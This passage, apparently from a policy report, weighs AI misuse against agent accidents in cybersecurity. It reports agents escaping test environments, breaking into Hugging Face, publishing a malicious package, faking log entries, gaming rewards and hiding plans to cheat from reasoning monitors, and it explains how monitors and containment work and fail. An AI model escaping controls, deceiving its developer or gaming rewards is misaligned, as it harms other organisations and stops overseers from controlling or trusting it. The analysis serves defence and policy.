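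An AI agent allowed to send out updates could make the same mistake, or could hide something harmful in an update in order to finish a task. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test reached only 15 systems, partly because nobody had a reason to install it, and the same code in a popular package would have spread much further.

In all these cases except Jaguar Land Rover, the damage was widespread because many organisations ran the same software or relied on the same service. Intent is therefore less useful for predicting the worst case than for predicting ordinary harm. An attacker has the advantage of being able to look for software that many organisations share, but a developer's own agent may already have access to it.

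### Why averages say little

Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large events account for much of the total. Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents costing $100,000 each in one year, 100 costing $1 million, ten costing $10 million and one costing $100 million. Each group adds up to $100 million, so one incident out of 1,111 causes a quarter of all the damage. In a year without that largest incident, the average loss per incident falls from $360,000 to $270,000, even though the underlying risk is the same.

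Resilience's claims are more uneven than that. In the first half of 2026, extortion made up 5.8 per cent of claims but 73 per cent of losses, so the average extortion claim cost about 44 times as much as the average claim of any other kind. Failures at suppliers caused 81.5 per cent of losses in early 2024 and 2.3 per cent in early 2026, though the number of supplier claims fell much less steeply. The share of losses fell mainly because nothing in 2026 resembled the attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments processor, which halted work at many organisations simultaneously.

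A short record can therefore miss the events that matter most, and capable AI agents have existed for about two years. Suppose a kind of accident costs $5 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is $100 million a year, but there is an 82 per cent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that it won't happen in a given decade. An estimate based on that decade's records would then be zero. If the accident happened once, the estimate would be $500 million a year, five times too high.

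The same applies to misuse, which also has rare, very large events. By the counted figures, misuse does more harm than accidents, but those figures can't show which of the two has the more dangerous extreme events.

### How often agents would have to fail

The two expected-loss formulas given earlier can be set equal to find the point at which accidents cost as much as misuse:

break-even failure rate = yearly loss from misuse ÷ (agent runs × damage per accident)

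If each accident costs $500,000, 120 accidents a year would match the invented figure of $60 million for misuse. If people start ten million agent runs a year, that is about one accident in every 83,000 runs. A person could watch an agent do thousands of tasks without a problem and still not know whether its accident rate was above or below that.

The next table applies rates from the tests described in the previous section to the same ten million runs.

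| Failure rate | Accidents | Cost at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 83,333 (break-even) | 120 | $60 million |
| 1 in 23,500 (Anthropic's first search) | 426 | $213 million |
| 1 in 69 million (Anthropic's wider search) | 0.15 | $73,000 |
| 1 in 12 (AISI's test) | 820,000 | $410 billion |

The result in the last row is absurd because AISI's hacking test was so unlike ordinary work. But Anthropic's two rates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, even though the company was looking for the same behaviour both times. We can't tell from this calculation which danger is greater until someone measures the rate in customers' work.

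The cost per accident matters just as much. If a typical accident costs $5,000, for some deleted files and an afternoon of repairs, agents would have to fail once in 833 runs for accidents to cost as much as misuse. If it costs $50 million, a little over one accident a year would be enough. Including the $5 billion accident from the earlier example would make accidents costlier than misuse even if every other failure cost nothing, since its expected cost is $100 million and misuse costs $60 million. But one could also add a similarly rare attack to the misuse total, and there is no good evidence about which of the two is more likely.

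### What distorts the count

Counts of accidents are probably too low by a larger factor than counts of extortion, because extortionists have to announce themselves and runaway agents don't. This doesn't apply to all misuse, since espionage and quiet theft are hidden too. The counts also lag behind events, because organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach, according to Baker Donelson. At that pace, a victim hacked in July 2026 would not contain the breach until March 2027. IBM's latest figures also stop two months before the first model completed one of AISI's simulated company attacks.

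Disclosure also varies. A few AI developers now publish their agents' break-ins, but a firm whose customer-service agent accidentally accesses another company's system may have no duty to tell anyone. Ransomware counts are incomplete too. Chainalysis first counted $813 million in payments for 2024 and later raised this to $892 million as it traced more of them.

A count can miss a known event because of how it is labelled. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database that the OECD does not treat as its official view, classes the break-ins at Hugging Face and another company as a "hazard", not an "incident", on the grounds that they had not yet done direct harm. But Hugging Face had lost control of a production server, and a count of only the database's incidents would leave out the best-documented accident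 of the year.

Insurance records can have the same problem. Estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 to 14 November 2026 ranged from $100 million to $700 million, according to Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*. Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, explains that much depends on whether a policy covers accidental failures. Where policies exclude them, the insurer's records will include attacks but omit equally expensive accidents.

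The hardest gap to fill is the denominator, the number of uses or attempts behind each count. Allianz cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology count of AI incidents that rose 48 per cent, from 307 in 2024 to 453 in 2025. Incidents per use fell by about a quarter if people used AI twice as much in 2025, but rose by about a quarter if they used it only a fifth more. The count for misuse has the same weakness, because nobody knows how many people attempted a break-in with AI's help and failed.

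## What can be done about each, and where the remedies conflict

Not knowing whether misuse or accident is the greater danger matters partly because only some precautions work against both. Others work only against a person with bad intentions or only against an agent that oversteps, and a few reduce one danger but increase the other.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on accidents | Main drawback |
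|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on hacking requests | Slow down users of closed models | Block some break-ins by agents | Also block defenders |
| Account bans and identity checks | Remove known attackers for a time | None | Criminals use stolen accounts |
| Early access for defenders | Gives them time to fix flaws | Leaves fewer flaws for agents to exploit | Small defenders may miss out |
| Sealed test environments | Little | Keep agents off the internet | Tests become less realistic |
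| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Can stop a customer's attack | Can stop an agent early | False alarms |
| Training that rewards stopping safely | Little | Makes overstepping less likely | Results are hard to verify |

### Refusals, bans and identity checks

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) judges safeguards on closed models "modestly effective" and expects attackers and developers to keep adapting to each other. Evidence from trials and criminal cases fits this. Refusals slowed some novices in RAND's trial, but the man in Addis Ababa was refused only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions.

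Whether a model refuses a request depends on the user's apparent purpose, so a user can avoid a refusal by lying. A filter separately checks requests and answers for banned material such as malicious software, so the same lie won't necessarily get past it. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked its three main incidents. But the agents in those incidents were not trying to get past a filter, whereas a criminal can reword a blocked request and try again. The finding is therefore better evidence that filters prevent accidents than that they prevent misuse.

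Account bans come after an attacker has started, and there appears to be no published measure of how long bans delay attackers. Identity checks come earlier, but they verify the customer, who may not be the person using the account. The man in Addis Ababa used a copy of Claude that belonged to a software developer, who would presumably have passed any identity check.

Rescorla concludes that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated, well-funded people from misusing AI, because they can run open-weight models. But low-resource attackers still preferred closed models in mid-2026, so safeguards on those models may delay them until a comparable open-weight model becomes easy to run.

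### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can use that delay to give defenders access first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI reserves more permissive versions of its models for security users it has approved.

A head start matters because attackers and defenders with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. According to Rescorla, software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers using AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this overlap would help defenders, but Rescorla thinks attackers will often use the shared flaws before the fixes reach users.

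Suppose an attacker and a defender each find the same flaw at a random time within 100 days of starting to look, and the defender needs another 30 days to deploy a fix. If they start together, the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is in place about 75 per cent of the time. If the defender starts 60 days earlier, that falls to about 25 per cent. If the defender also cuts the repair time to ten days, it falls to about 12 per cent.

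Mozilla's 271 fixes came from this kind of early access, so they are a poor guide to how defenders will do when attackers have the same model. Rescorla accepts that defenders may eventually use AI to remove the flaws but expects attackers to outpace them in the short term. AI could also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of flaw. But engineers can't easily review so much new code, so nobody yet knows how much safer the result would be.

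Fixing flaws helps against accidents too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used flaws that a criminal could also have used.

### Containing agents and stopping them

Before the July incidents, Anthropic had relied mostly on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules the company now asks outside testers to follow. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to break out, under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution.

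Another rule is to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. Claude Mythos 5 had been told there was no internet. When it found a working connection, it wrote in its reasoning that the connection was part of a simulation, though it may not have believed this. An instruction to stay offline would still have applied.

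Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Isolation alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents used previously unknown flaws to escape an environment the company had tested. Developers therefore also need to detect and stop escapes.

Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In its later tests, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. OpenAI relies more on people for now. When staff receive one of its most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour may be too long, since the malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour and 15 systems installed it. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

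Because dangerous runs are rare, stopping every suspicious run would mostly interrupt harmless ones. Suppose ten of ten million runs are dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. Staff would get about 1,010 alerts, 99 per cent of them false, and might start to dismiss the real ones. Similarly, reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks, and staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alert.

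Having a person supervise each agent isn't a reliable substitute. In the trial with experienced testers, most of the people using an agent still ended up attacking forbidden systems.

### Changing what training rewards

Containment limits what a reckless agent can do, and better training could make agents less reckless. To test one likely cause of recklessness, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

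This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause dangerous behaviour well beyond the original tasks. It doesn't measure how much ordinary training contributes, because every task in the experiment was faulty and another AI model simulated the results of every action. But faulty tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

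Developers can remove such tasks or change what they reward. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and give credit for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, for example by adding notes addressed to an imaginary reviewer.

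Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, but still not reliably. Anthropic also found that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, so it can't be sure it has removed the cause.

Training can also undermine monitoring. If developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and cheat anyway. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that it had accidentally used the model's reasoning in some training runs. Monitoring this reasoning is most useful when developers don't also train the model to pass the monitoring.

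### Testing for misuse can cause accidents

Testers have to turn off a model's safeguards to learn what a criminal who got past them could do with it. The July accidents happened under these conditions. Developers can't simply stop such tests, partly because of European law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, and that the accompanying code of practice calls for results that reflect the model's full ability.

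Hacking tests are also unusually likely to go wrong. They reward a model for being persistent and getting round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times.

Making the tests safer can make them less informative. A model without internet access, as on AISI's Zero Energy range, may do worse than it would for a real attacker. Using only tasks with known solutions removes impossible tasks, but also removes unsolved ones that would reveal a new ability. Testers could keep some unsolved tasks and give the model credit for reporting that it is stuck.

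Developers can avoid much of the conflict by turning off the filter that blocks hacking while keeping a monitor that ends the run if the model leaves the test. This takes time and money. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI is tightening its controls on tests even though this will slow its research.

### When safeguards block the defenders

Safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's response to the break-in. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked this work because it involved submitting real attack commands and code. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead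 of the usual days.

OpenAI had run its models without the usual safeguards, and the victim then couldn't get the help it needed from models that had them. Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready to run on one's own computers before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords in the attack records from reaching an outside company. It did not conclude that developers should remove the safeguards.

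OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted security users. Such programmes reduce the conflict for organisations that have already joined, but a small firm may first hear of them when it is under attack. Stricter checks make it harder for both criminals and unknown defenders to join. If 1,000 small defenders and ten criminals apply, a check that rejects 90 per cent of the criminals and 30 per cent of the defenders keeps out nine criminals and 300 defenders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each criminal would do and whether they could get similar help elsewhere.

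Open-weight models make the same trade-off harder to manage. Their developers can't ban a user or stop a run, but defenders can use them without permission. Rescorla argues that restricting them would do little to stop criminals, because capable ones are already widely available. This is a strong argument against trying to recall old models, but a weaker one against delaying a better model that could do things the existing ones can't. A delay of a few months would give defenders more time to fix flaws, though defenders without access to a closed model would also have to wait for the better one.

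Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model directly, but this doesn't guarantee it is safe. Rescorla warns that a developer could train a model to write insecure code only for particular customers, and users would have no practical way to rule this out. He recommends that Western governments and companies produce open-weight models that defenders have reason to trust.

### What the laws cover

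California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the main American law on these risks now in force, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the relevant authority within 24 hours.

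The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For hacking, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whether they are misuse or accidents. An attack that a person directs closely, as BabidiGhost's hacker did with 1,801 orders, seems to fall outside this part of the definition however much damage it does.

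New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it adds a registration scheme for developers but lacks SB 53's whistleblower protection. It also covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the act has a 72-hour reporting deadline and that, like SB 53, it binds only model developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, which will begin in 2028.

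All three laws define a reportable incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this definition may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

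When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they did. Investigators later found that some of the agents had faked entries in their records, which strengthens the case that they deceived their developer. It is still unclear whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and that uncertainty would give a reluctant company a reason not to report.

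The state might not learn much even from a reported incident, because the developer only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for accidents has nothing to report. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 more broadly for requiring companies to disclose their intentions without setting real safety requirements.

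European law worked better in this case, partly by luck. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading isn't binding. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the law probably covered the incident because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages,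 some of which tried to steal passwords.

The institute recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or attacking a system on its own, even if nobody is harmed. This would be clearer than asking a company to judge whether catastrophe has become more likely. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable systems for detecting incidents. Reporting might still make honest companies look worse than careless ones, so the institute also suggests that European regulators protect reporting companies from penalties, as aviation regulators do.

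California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose wider incident reporting and a way to shut models down in an emergency. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, which are not yet law, include mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training as well as before release, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A shutdown order could stop a runaway agent at a laboratory or cut off every customer of a closed model, including defenders, but it couldn't reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

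International commitments are weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States and China did not sign.

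### What to do first

A laboratory that fears misuse most will spend first on filters, customer checks and a staged release, while one that fears accidents most will start with containment, monitoring and better training tasks. Both need secure tests first, because a laboratory runs a model before anyone outside can misuse it. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. Misuse matters more later, when the laboratory decides whom to give the model to and whether to publish its weights.

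Whether a government treats misuse or accidents as the bigger concern affects who gets money and who has to follow new rules. If misuse is the bigger concern, it should first help likely victims. Rescorla would start with critical systems such as hospitals, power and water, and with widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Many of these organisations have little money for security. In August, the Governor of California (2026) warned that a billion-dollar federal programme for state and local cybersecurity had uncertain long-term funding. If accidents are the bigger concern, a government should start with the developers, by requiring incident reports and gaining the power to inspect laboratories and stop dangerous runs. Better reporting would be a sensible early step in either case, because it costs little and would help show which danger is growing faster.

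Whether misuse or accident is the bigger concern matters least to a small firm, which needs much the same defences against a criminal as against a stranger's runaway agent. It should install fixes quickly, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups that an intruder can't delete. If it uses agents itself, it should give each one only the access its task needs. Rescorla advises planning as though the model were malicious, since it may make a mistake or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself.

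The alliance also repeats Hugging Face's advice to have a self-hosted model ready for emergencies. Few small firms have the computers or staff to run one, so a more realistic step is to arrange help in advance from a security company that has such a model or trusted access to a closed one. Some of those companies were already turning victims away in autumn 2026.
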